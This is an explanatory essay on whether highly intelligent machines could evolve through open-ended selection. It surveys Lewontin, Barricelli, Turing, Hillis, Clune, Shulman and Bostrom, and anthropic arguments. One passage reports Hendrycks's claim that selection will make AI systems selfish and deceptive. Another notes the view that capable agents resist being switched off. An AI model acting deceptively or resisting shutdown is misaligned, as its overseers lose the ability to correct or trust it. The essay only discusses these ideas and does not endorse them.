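# Could highly intelligent machines arise by themselves through open-ended selection?

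## What it would mean for machine intelligence to arise by itself

Engineers usually build intelligent machines on purpose. They choose a task, decide how to measure success, and adjust the machine until it succeeds. An alternative is to fill a computer with programs that copy themselves imperfectly, let the better copiers take over, and see whether intelligence evolves. The idea of running evolution on a computer is about as old as the computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), a short history of the subject, reports that people seem to have had the idea independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. For the next thirty years, most researchers who used it treated it as a practical tool for optimisation. The larger ambition returned in the late 1980s with artificial life, a field whose researchers study living systems by trying to build them.

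The claim is that highly intelligent, autonomous machines could arise without anyone designing them, if variation and selection ran for long enough in a rich enough setting.

The objection is that such a process would have to pass through agents with varied motives, like those of humans. A pure optimiser, meaning an agent with one fixed goal that does everything else only as a means to it, would not become highly intelligent this way.

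Both statements combine claims that biologists, artificial-life researchers and philosophers have usually argued for separately. Several words in the statements also have more than one meaning.

### Selection, and evolution that does not stop

Selection is the process by which variants that persist or copy themselves better become more common. The standard account of when it happens comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

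1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect, so that the descendants of successful individuals tend to be successful too.

Lewontin concluded that anything in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, so the conditions are not limited to genes or organisms. He also pointed out that they do not require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster.

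Selection can act on programs as well as bacteria. Suppose a computer's memory holds a program that only copies itself, taking ten steps per copy. A copying error then drops a useless instruction, producing a variant that takes nine. If we start with one of each, memory is unlimited, and every program keeps copying itself, then after 90 steps there are 2⁹ = 512 programs of the old kind and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the new. After 900 steps, the new kind outnumbers the old by 1,024 to 1. All three conditions hold, because the programs differ in speed, speed affects how many copies they leave, and the copies inherit the speed. Each program is a replicator, a thing that causes copies of itself to be made.

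The better copier is the shorter program, and selection here would keep favouring programs that carry only what they need for copying. Lewontin's conditions include nothing about intelligence or even complexity. Which variant spreads depends on the surroundings, as he illustrated with test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, which an added enzyme can copy. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage.

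So the claim requires selection that keeps producing new things, which artificial-life researchers call open-ended evolution. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, defines it informally as "evolutionary dynamics in which new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". By contrast, a search for a program that sorts lists of numbers has an end point. The experimenter writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each variant and determines which ones reproduce. Once a variant sorts every list correctly in the fewest possible steps, no other can score higher. The search has then succeeded, but nothing in the set-up would push the programs towards anything else.

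According to Taylor, evolution could avoid this only if the standard of success keeps changing. In nature, other evolving organisms change what it takes to survive by competing, preying and altering their surroundings. Taylor says plainly that Lewontin's three ingredients do not guarantee such change, and he considers this the main lesson of sixty years of work on digital organisms.

The definition is loose, and attempts to tighten it have had little success. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several competing definitions, some requiring endless novelty and others an unlimited rise in complexity. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model by Hintze that generates new entities without end, all of them statistically much the same. Few people would count that as open-ended evolution, so Packard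 and colleagues require "interesting" new kinds of entity, but they concede that the word is vague and subjective. Even an agreed test would settle only half of the present question, since a world could keep producing interesting new kinds of beetle forever without producing a mind.

### Three grades of "spontaneous"

Saying that intelligence arose "by itself" can mean at least three things, which differ in how much a person supplied.

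1. Even the replicators arise from random material. Nobody writes the first self-copying program.
2. Somebody supplies replication, but nobody selects for intelligence. If it appears, it appears because it helped its owners to survive and copy themselves.
3. Somebody selects for intelligent behaviour, but nobody designs how it works. The experimenter sets the test and does not know in advance what will pass it.

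Life on Earth belongs to grade 1, assuming that chemistry produced the first replicators unaided. The evolutionary argument for machine intelligence uses it as a precedent, reasoning from the fact that selection has already produced human minds. Tierra is an artificial world, meaning a computer simulation in which programs or agents live, compete and may reproduce. It belongs to grade 2 because its designer wrote the first self-copying program by hand. Evolution used as an optimisation tool belongs to grade 3, as do most of its practical successes. An evolved program that performs well on a set test is therefore decent evidence that people can obtain a solution without understanding it, but much weaker evidence that the same ability would have appeared without the test.

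Many disputes arise because people confuse these grades. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that present-day AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions: there are many different models, new ones descend from old ones, and weaker ones lose out in the market. He infers that AI systems will tend to become selfish and deceptive, as evolved creatures often are. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) accepts the premise but rejects the inference. Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and dogs, but people decide which dogs breed, and they have mostly bred against aggression. Boudry argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that selection by developers, customers and regulators is not blind. Hendrycks therefore draws a conclusion that fits grade 2 from a process that is still largely at grade 3. He would reply that competition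 will push people to hand over more of the choosing, but that is a forecast about who will do the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions cannot settle.

### Barricelli, Turing and Hillis

The earliest substantial experiments already crossed these boundaries. Nils Aall Barricelli ran them between 1953 and 1956 on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The machine had a total memory of four kilobytes, as Freeman Dyson recalls in a passage on the Institute's *Nils A. Barricelli* page. Barricelli wanted to know whether copying, mutation and selection were enough to explain living things, and he tested this on the simplest replicators he could think of, whole numbers written in a row of squares.

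*Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (Barricelli, 1962) begins with a rule under which every number stays where it is and also copies itself into the next row. A 3 puts its copy three squares to the right, and a −3 puts its copy three squares to the left. When two numbers collide in a square, a formula turns them into a new number, which serves as a mutation. Some numbers survive and others disappear, so there is selection. But Barricelli observed that the numbers never become anything more complex than numbers, however long the process runs.

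Barricelli then changed the rule so that no number could reproduce alone. Under the new rule, a number moves by its own value, so a 5 in square 10 goes to square 15 of the next row. If square 15 of the old row held a different number, say −3, a second 5 also appears in square 7 of the next row, three squares to the left of where the first 5 started. In one run that contained only the numbers 5, 1 and −3, the row settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern (5, −3, 1, −3, blank, −3, 1, blank) that reproduced itself as a unit. Barricelli called such patterns symbioorganisms and warned readers not to think of them as alive. He expected more from them than from single numbers because joining *n* elements, each with two possible states, raises the number of possible forms from two to 2ⁿ.

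Another run started from coin tosses. Two heads put a 1 in a square, two tails put a −1, and one of each left it blank. With mutation switched on, several symbioorganisms formed, including a parasite that fell apart on its own but multiplied beside a host, which it gradually destroyed. This comes close to grade 1 because the organised replicators came out of random material, but it falls short because Barricelli supplied the rule by which single numbers copy. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues reran his experiments, and in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) they see a close parallel with 2024 work by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in which self-copying programs emerged from random ones. The researchers in that work also supplied a rule in advance, since they fixed the interpreter that executes the programs.

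The Princeton runs used rows of 512 numbers and lasted more than 5,000 generations. They also had a problem that has persisted in the field since. Within a few hundred generations, one primitive symbioorganism would fill the whole row, after which no collision produced a mutation and nothing changed. Barricelli called this homogeneity. Evolution stopped even though there was no fitness function, so leaving out a target does not guarantee open-endedness. According to Ashford and colleagues' summary of his findings, worlds with one rule throughout produced symbioorganisms but no open-ended evolution, while worlds with different rules in different patches kept changing for longer.

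Later Barricelli had his creatures compete at a simple game called Tac Tix. When two of them tried to reproduce into the same space, the computer read their numbers as strategies for the game, and the winner reproduced. Their play improved over the generations. But Barricelli had chosen the skill that decided which creatures reproduced, so the work had moved most of the way to grade 3.

Alan Turing started at grade 3 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, then trying altered versions and keeping the better ones. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to fix it. He also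 expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. He reported that in his one trial of the idea he taught a machine a few things, but he did not consider the trial really successful.

The boldest reading of "by itself" drops selection too, and supposes that a big enough network of artificial neurons would begin to think, much as water molecules form snowflakes. The computer designer Daniel Hillis found this idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it, but he doubted it in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). The notion of emergence gives a builder no guidance on what to connect to what, and no insight into why the result should work. Hillis thought the obstacle was the lack of some understanding of the principles, not size. He roughly estimated that an adult human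 has learned about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, which was within reach of the computers of the day. Physicists could reproduce whirlpools by simulating crowds of very crude particles, but only because they knew enough about fluids to tell which features of real molecules mattered.

Hillis thought that people could achieve a lot with a little understanding, and his evidence was his own experiment. He evolved programs for sorting numbers, with each program's chance of survival depending on how accurately and efficiently it sorted. After tens of thousands of generations, the population of hundreds of thousands of programs contained very efficient sorters, and he could not explain in detail how they worked. He added that if the run had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. This is a pure case of grade 3, and it does not support the idea that a network wakes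 up once it is large enough. Hillis guessed that an emergent system would start as a "metabolic substrate", not yet intelligent, on which intelligence might grow once people had taught it what they know. Today's large language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they look much more like that guess than like the snowflake.

### Intelligence, autonomy and motives

"Highly intelligent" here means able to solve a wide range of problems at least as well as people do, including kinds of problems that neither the agent nor its ancestors have met. A program that only sorts numbers does not qualify, however well it sorts. "Autonomous" means that the agent keeps itself going and decides what to do next without a person directing it. Boudry's stricter test, borrowed from the study of domestic animals, is whether the creature or its keeper controls its reproduction. By that test,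 he judged the AI systems of early 2025 thoroughly domesticated.

An agent can have intelligence or autonomy without the other. A bacterium is autonomous but has little intelligence, while a system that only answers hard questions when asked may be very intelligent and have no autonomy. Boudry holds that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, or whether it wants anything. Others define intelligence as skill in achieving goals, and expect any capable agent to protect itself because it cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off. Even on that view, something has to give the agent its goals. Anyone who argues that selection would produce intelligence therefore still has to show that it would also produce autonomy.

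The word "goal" often refers to two different things, objectives and motives. An objective is the quantity that a search or training process is set to increase, and Soros and colleagues say an outside observer may choose it in advance. A motive is a standing tendency inside the agent to seek or avoid something, such as hunger, curiosity or a liking for company. Turing's child machine illustrates the difference. He defined a reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and noted that this does not require the machine to have feelings. A teacher could therefore train the machine toward an objective whether or not it acquires any motives.

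Dog breeders wanted docile animals and largely got them, but Boudry notes that dogs still bite now and then and resist going to the vet. Dogs have kept a good deal of the self-preservation motive they inherited from wolves. A process with a single objective can therefore produce an agent with several motives, so showing that one objective is enough does not show that a pure optimiser is enough.

"Mixed motives" is also ambiguous. It can mean several motives inside one agent, as in a dog that is both fond of its owner and afraid of the vet. It can also mean different motives across a population, as when most dog breeds are gentle and a few have been selected to fight other animals. A population of single-minded optimisers with different goals has only the second kind of mixture, and a population of identical copies of one conflicted agent has only the first. Humans have both, so their example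 does not show which kind the objection requires. An experiment in which a varied population outperforms a uniform one is evidence about variety between agents, but does not show whether any single agent needs to be curious, hungry and sociable at once.

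## The case that intelligence will emerge if selection is given room

People who expect selection to produce intelligent machines rely on the precedent of the human mind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long.
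3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be such artificial intelligence.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and the things that might prevent it include disasters, bans and lack of interest. The support for premise 2 is that people, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster.

Chalmers lists several possible objections: evolution may have needed outside help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He answers by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. That makes premise 2 easier to accept, but it moves the doubt about luck into premise 1, which now also requires that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Biology settles that evolution produced human intelligence, but not whether it needed that luck.

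Three decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a more concrete case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight. Moravec wrote that "With enough power anything will fly", and clumsy aeroplanes then taught engineers the aerodynamics they needed to build better ones. He expected faster computers to do for intelligence what stronger engines had done for flight, perhaps by the next decade. That was far too optimistic, and Chalmers concedes that every route to machine intelligence has proved surprisingly difficult.

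Moravec also argued more generally that nothing evolved can be impossibly hard to design. Suppose a device has 30 parts and each part comes in two versions. Trying every combination means testing 2³⁰ devices, about a billion. Choosing the parts in six groups of five means testing only 6 × 2⁵ = 192 combinations, plus some work on how the groups fit together. Evolution had to build in stages, from amino acids to cells to organs, so anything it built must be reachable in stages. This shortcut works only if you can tell whether a group of five is any good before the rest exists. For natural selection, each stage must already help the organism.

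The comparison with flight is less helpful to anyone who thinks that machine intelligence will evolve, because engineers built aeroplanes without having to evolve them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imagined sceptic of early aviation who warns that people may have to evolve flying machines through generations of crashes.

Selection has one advantage over Moravec's appeal to computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects that the field's existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. An engineer would have to find the missing ideas, whereas someone running an evolutionary process only has to provide a setting in which they would arise.

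### Two arguments from the same fact

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two separate arguments in this reasoning. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
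4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Premise 2 is open to challenge because any species able to ask the question will find that it evolved, however unlikely that was (an observation selection effect).

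Accepting premise 3 requires some confidence in engineers, and the evidence for that confidence has to come from outside the argument. Shulman and Bostrom add that too much confidence would make the argument pointless. Someone who expects engineers to solve even the problems that blind evolution can't solve doesn't need an argument from evolution.

After premise 3, the argument does not depend on selection. The conclusion would be true whether a team wrote a mind line by line or evolved one. The argument therefore supports engineering as much as emergence and favours none of the three grades of "spontaneous".

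The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and then continues differently:

3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the optimising that natural selection did in our evolutionary past.
4. So, before long, people will be able to evolve systems comparable to some of evolution's products, including systems with human-level intelligence.

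This argument does concern selection, but the grade it supports depends on how people run the process. A faithful replay of life's history, with no test for intelligence, would be grade 2, or grade 1 if it started before the first replicators. Shulman and Bostrom judge that the computing needed for such a replay is far out of reach, so they look for ways to reduce it. An experimenter could write a fitness function that rewards intelligence, set tests of gradually rising difficulty, and choose a world that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. In each case a person is selecting for intelligence, so the version of the argument that needs less computing supports only grade 3.

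Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much these measures would save, and they say that without an estimate one has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty. This is awkward for people who believe intelligence will emerge through selection, because their case then depends on an argument that isn't specifically about selection.

### Algorithms that generate intelligence

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes a research programme, based on the precedent of evolution, to build an "AI-generating algorithm" that would itself learn how to produce general AI. One of his reasons is that learned components have kept replacing hand-designed ones in machine learning. For decades, researchers wrote rules by hand for detecting edges and textures in images, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own detectors did better. His other reason is that evolution has already produced general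 intelligence, which makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work".

The algorithm would learn three things that people usually design. One is a neural network's architecture, or layout, which a search program can vary and test. By 2019 such a search had found the network with the best result on ImageNet, a popular test of image recognition.

Another is the learning algorithm. A slow outer loop trains a network on many tasks and rewards it for learning new ones quickly, until the network contains its own faster way of learning. Clune compares this with evolution, a slow process that produced brains able to learn within a lifetime.

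The algorithm would also generate the environments in which agents learn, including the rewards that define success there. Clune considers this the hardest of the three and the least studied. He suggests keeping a new environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than agents that start from nothing, and if they still have something to learn in it. The first condition excludes arbitrary puzzles unrelated to anything else, and the second excludes repetition. He offers this as an idea to test and says he does not know the answer.

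Clune would let challenges multiply as they did on Earth, where gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. He expects that general intelligence would eventually appear as the solution to some challenge, and that people would recognize it. He prefers this to rewarding environments for producing more intelligent agents because he doubts that anyone could measure intelligence well enough. He also argues, using an example from Stanley and Lehman, that even a good measure would not help much. Nobody could breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because the tests would not distinguish one bacterium from another.

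This open-ended version is fairly close to grade 2, since nobody tests for general intelligence. But the agents still pursue rewards within each environment, and people supply the neural networks and the rules for moving agents between niches. Clune acknowledges that the approach does not start from a soup of atoms. He also objects to calling it evolutionary, because the outer loop could use gradient methods, which calculate small corrections to a network instead of selecting among variants.

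That flexibility weakens Clune's best evidence. Life on Earth shows that Darwinian evolution can produce a mind, but it is much weaker evidence that a designed procedure with a few of evolution's features could do so, especially when nobody knows which features mattered. Clune thought this route was more likely to produce general AI first than building it by hand, though he was very uncertain.

### Why open-endedness is supposed to matter

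Clune's programme depends on a process that keeps producing new challenges and new solutions. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) had suggested in *Open-endedness* that such a process could be "a path to AI, or the path to AI". They were optimistic because a process can be simpler than its products. A human brain has trillions of connections, but the evolutionary process that built it may be much easier to describe, and so easier to program. This is a fair point about the rules of evolution, but much of the necessary complexity may have been in the world where those rules operated. Stanley and colleagues also concede that the familiar account of selection, fitness and competition does not explain how to write a program that keeps inventing.

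In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) tied intelligence more strictly to open-ended exploration. They claim that a system will become increasingly general "if and only if" such exploration keeps broadening what it can do. They compare how general systems are instead of defining general intelligence outright. If one assistant handles 60 out of 100 tasks acceptably, and another handles those 60 at least as well plus ten more, the second is more general relative to those tasks.

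They picture an inner loop that trains the system on the data it has, and an outer loop that searches for new data or new tasks just beyond its present ability. An assistant that learned once from a fixed set of conversations would soon be out of date, while one with an outer loop would keep finding things it could almost do and learning to do them.

The claim applies only if the system remembers its old solutions and keeps finding new challenges indefinitely. Such a system would become more general almost by definition. It is harder to determine whether any real process meets these conditions.

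*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) extended the argument to systems that outperform every human at a wide range of tasks. Human societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them would need the same capacity. Hughes and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, thought that training on a fixed collection of human data was unlikely to provide it. Making discoveries requires continually adapting to what one has just found, and people rarely record that process fully enough for a machine to copy it.

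They also gave a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
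- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

For example, an engineer who has studied ten designs might predict the 20th with an error of 3 and the 40th with an error of 5. Novelty requires that there always be a later design that she would predict even less accurately. Learnability requires that her predictions improve as she studies more designs. After studying 20 more, for instance, her error on the 40th might fall from 5 to 2.

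A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once a viewer has learned that it is static, later static is no harder to predict. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. The definition presumably also excludes Hintze's model, whose endless new entities were all statistically alike.

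Even if superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness, a system can be open-ended without being generally intelligent. For example, the program AlphaGo could only play Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from.

Their proposed remedy is to combine open-ended search with foundation models, which are large models trained on human data. The models would generate variations and predict which results people would find interesting. Because this plan uses variation and selection under human guidance, it gives little reason to expect intelligence from selection alone.

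### How an arms race could reward general ability

In *Evolving AI*, a short essay for the website Edge, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman (2015) describes a process with much less guidance. He starts by observing that every natural intelligence fails somewhere. A greylag goose looks after her eggs but will abandon them for a volleyball, which she treats as an enormous egg. Male jewel beetles leave females and try to mate with beer bottles.

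Other creatures can exploit such failures through mimicry, deception or parasitism, which leads to arms races. Hoffman writes, "The limits of each intelligence are an engine of evolution." He expects AI systems to join these arms races as computing resources grow and become better connected, creating niches where the systems can reproduce, compete and evolve. This scenario belongs to grade 2 because nobody selects for intelligence.

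Hoffman predicts surprises. He does not predict general intelligence, and expects the new systems to be strong where people are weak and weak where people are strong. Getting from arms races to general ability takes a further argument, which could go like this:

1. An agent relies on a fixed rule, such as "sit on the largest egg". The rule works as long as nothing takes advantage of it.
2. A parasite begins to lay very large eggs in the agent's nest. Agents with a correction, such as "ignore speckled eggs", leave more offspring, and the correction spreads.
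3. The parasite evolves plain eggs. Suppose that a new trick appears every ten generations, while an inherited correction takes thirty to spread. Inherited corrections now always arrive too late.
4. An agent that can learn to spot a new trick within its own lifetime does better than one with inherited corrections, provided that learning does not cost too much.
5. The parasites now face opponents that learn, so selection favours parasites whose behaviour changes with what their opponents have learned. That in turn favours opponents that can anticipate the parasites.
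6. If agents meet many kinds of rivals and problems, a skill that carries over to new cases is worth more than a separate skill for each.

The argument is weakest at steps 4 and 6. An arms race can continue indefinitely without brains, as the one between immune systems and parasites does, and Shulman and Bostrom cite it as an example of selection acting on something other than intelligence. They also note that intelligence has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation. In a very dangerous world, an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned.

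Step 6 needs a varied world. Clune points out that programs have become excellent at Go and the video game Dota by playing against themselves, but this practice will never teach them to drive or write poetry. He thinks arms races have failed to produce an explosion of complexity because only the agents change while the rest of their world stays fixed. Hoffman's connected computers might avoid this problem, since people keep adding new software and new uses. But the variety would then come largely from human activity, making the process less independent.

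### The premises that carry the weight

For this argument to work, selection has to tend towards intelligence. Moravec thought that it did, at least in animals that move around. In *Robots That Rove* he wrote that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility", because a mobile life brings challenges and opportunities that a stationary one does not. His best evidence was the octopus, whose large brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates. He described one that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl and, after probing the bowl and retreating to its lair several times, pulled the cork. This is good evidence that selection can produce problem-solving more than once, but weaker evidence that it tends towards human-level intelligence, because no octopus has that and most of the octopus's mollusc relatives are shellfish that stay in one place.

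Artificial evolution also has to keep finding new things, and Stanley and colleagues admitted in 2017 that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon stopped doing so. AdA, a later agent that was not evolutionary, learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, but it showed little that was new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They think a richer world and a more capable agent would keep producing new behavior for longer, but that does not show that it would continue long enough to produce general intelligence.

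Finally, someone must have enough computing power to run the process. Clune hopes to keep only the few features of evolution that mattered, so that the process does not need a computer the size of a planet. Most of the reduction in computing that Shulman and Bostrom describe comes from steering the process towards intelligence. Without steering, it would need far more computing.

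## The case that human-level intelligence is a rare accident

The evolutionary argument works only if human intelligence is a fairly normal result of evolution, a scenario Shulman and Bostrom call Non-hard Intelligence. In the opposite scenario, Hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are scarce, no smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces a species with human-level intelligence.

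A less extreme figure would still support the view that selection does not tend towards high intelligence, as long as another run of evolution, on a planet or in a computer, would probably fail to produce it.

### What our own existence tells us

If a million planets have life and intelligence evolves on 90% of them, there will be 900,000 civilisations. If it evolves on one in 100,000, there will be about ten. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution produced it, so someone who knows only that her own species evolved can't tell which case she is in. This is an observation selection effect, because the planets where intelligence didn't evolve have nobody on them to notice.

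Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Suppose animals with sonar evolve on either 1% or 90% of planets with civilisations. A civilisation can exist without them, so finding sonar on Earth favours the higher figure by 90 to 1.

Some people reject the idea that our existence is uninformative. The physicist Brandon Carter, who started much of this debate in 1983, applied the idea to the origin of life. According to *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), he reasoned that the probability of finding life on Earth is 1 whether or not life starts easily, so finding it should not change anyone's opinion about how easily life starts. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) builds on an objection by Whitmire, who argues that Carter gets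 a probability of 1 only by treating the evidence as already known. Whitmire says we should instead ask how probable life on Earth was beforehand, and it was more probable if life starts easily. But beforehand, nobody had a reason to ask about Earth in particular. We single it out because we live on it, which brings the selection effect back.

Two principles for handling such evidence give opposite answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all members of civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss in which heads creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Under SSA, waking up in a room is no evidence about the coin, because everybody wakes up in a room either way. If you then learn that your room is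 one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would have such a room after heads but only 1% of people would after tails. For evolution, SSA implies that our existence is not evidence for either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence, but that details which vary between civilisations can be.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. On waking up, you should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. In the example of the million planets, someone who started out undecided should favour easy evolution by 90,000 to 1, if all civilisations are about the same size. With Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so SIA would support the evolutionary argument against almost any biological evidence for Hard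 Intelligence. It does not favour the fastest possible evolution, though, because few civilisations would then find themselves on a planet as old as ours. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule that avoids this preference for crowded universes. The rule multiplies the chance that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the chance that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. In the example of the million planets, if intelligence evolves easily, the first chance is 90,000 times higher and the second 90,000 times lower, so they cancel. If either this rule or SSA is right, the argument has to rest on the details of Earth's history.

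### Clever animals and their common ancestor

Every civilisation is bound to find that its own lineage led to high intelligence, however rarely that happens. This selection effect doesn't guarantee that other lineages became clever separately. Examples of convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages, are therefore some of the best evidence that the effect doesn't undermine.

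The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, a test of self-recognition. Apes are at least as able, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves independently, because humans and chimpanzees shared their ancestors until about six million years ago and probably inherited much of their common ability.

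The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could rerun evolution, we would get a completely different biosphere with different minds. In *Evolution of brains and computers*, Solé and Seoane contrast this view with evidence of convergent evolution. Birds and mammals learn and make decisions in similar ways despite having very different brain structures. This similarity makes Gould's view hard to accept for crow-level problem-solving.

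But all these animals inherited neurons, and nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom use eyes to show why this matters. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies look like separate inventions, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their worm-like common ancestor already had. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature of its nerve cells that both octopuses and crows needed to become clever. Even if that feature took extraordinary luck to evolve, we would see the same clever animals today.

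Shulman lists three remaining explanations. The first is that human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. The second is that the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, which would explain why we descend from it. The third is that octopuses, crows and chimpanzees may have come most of the way to human-level intelligence by ordinary selection, with an improbable step still separating them from humans. An unusual nervous system would be less of an obstacle for machines, because a programmer can supply artificial neurons, provided that these copy whatever was special about the originals. An improbable last step would be a more serious problem. An octopus may solve problems by methods that do not extend to science, much as a chess program can beat every human player but be hard to adapt to anything else.

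No other living species has human-level intelligence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts a debate about this between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr pointed out that out of roughly 50 billion species, only one had evolved such intelligence. Sagan replied that if there are enough routes to intelligence, their combined chance can be high even if each one is very unlikely. Mayr's count also treats species as independent trials, which they are not. All other human species, including the Neanderthals, are extinct, and the first species to dominate the world with tools may prevent a second from evolving. If so, we would be alone whether or not intelligence evolves easily.

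### Hard steps

The other evidence that survives the selection effect is timing. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support complex life, which will end in roughly a billion years as the Sun gets brighter. Carter thought this was a strange coincidence, since the lifetime of a star and the speed of evolution depend on unrelated processes. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than the Sun ages, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer, which would mean that most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late, as Earth did.

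He proposed that our ancestors had passed through one or more hard steps, which are necessary transitions that would take longer to occur, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that makes the effects of such steps easier to see. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. The times in a successful attempt might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took noticeably less time, but the other three took about as long as each other, even though the last is a hundred times harder than the third.

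To see why, suppose that each of *n* steps can happen only after the one before it, and then has the same small chance λ of happening per billion years. Over a habitable period of *T* billion years, the chance of completing all of them is roughly (λ*T*)ⁿ/*n*!. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, their times are spread like *n* moments picked at random from the period. These times divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1), and the last gap is the time left after intelligence appears. This remains true when some steps are far harder than others. With 5.5 billion habitable years and 1.1 billion of them left, *n* + 1 is about 5, which suggests four hard steps.

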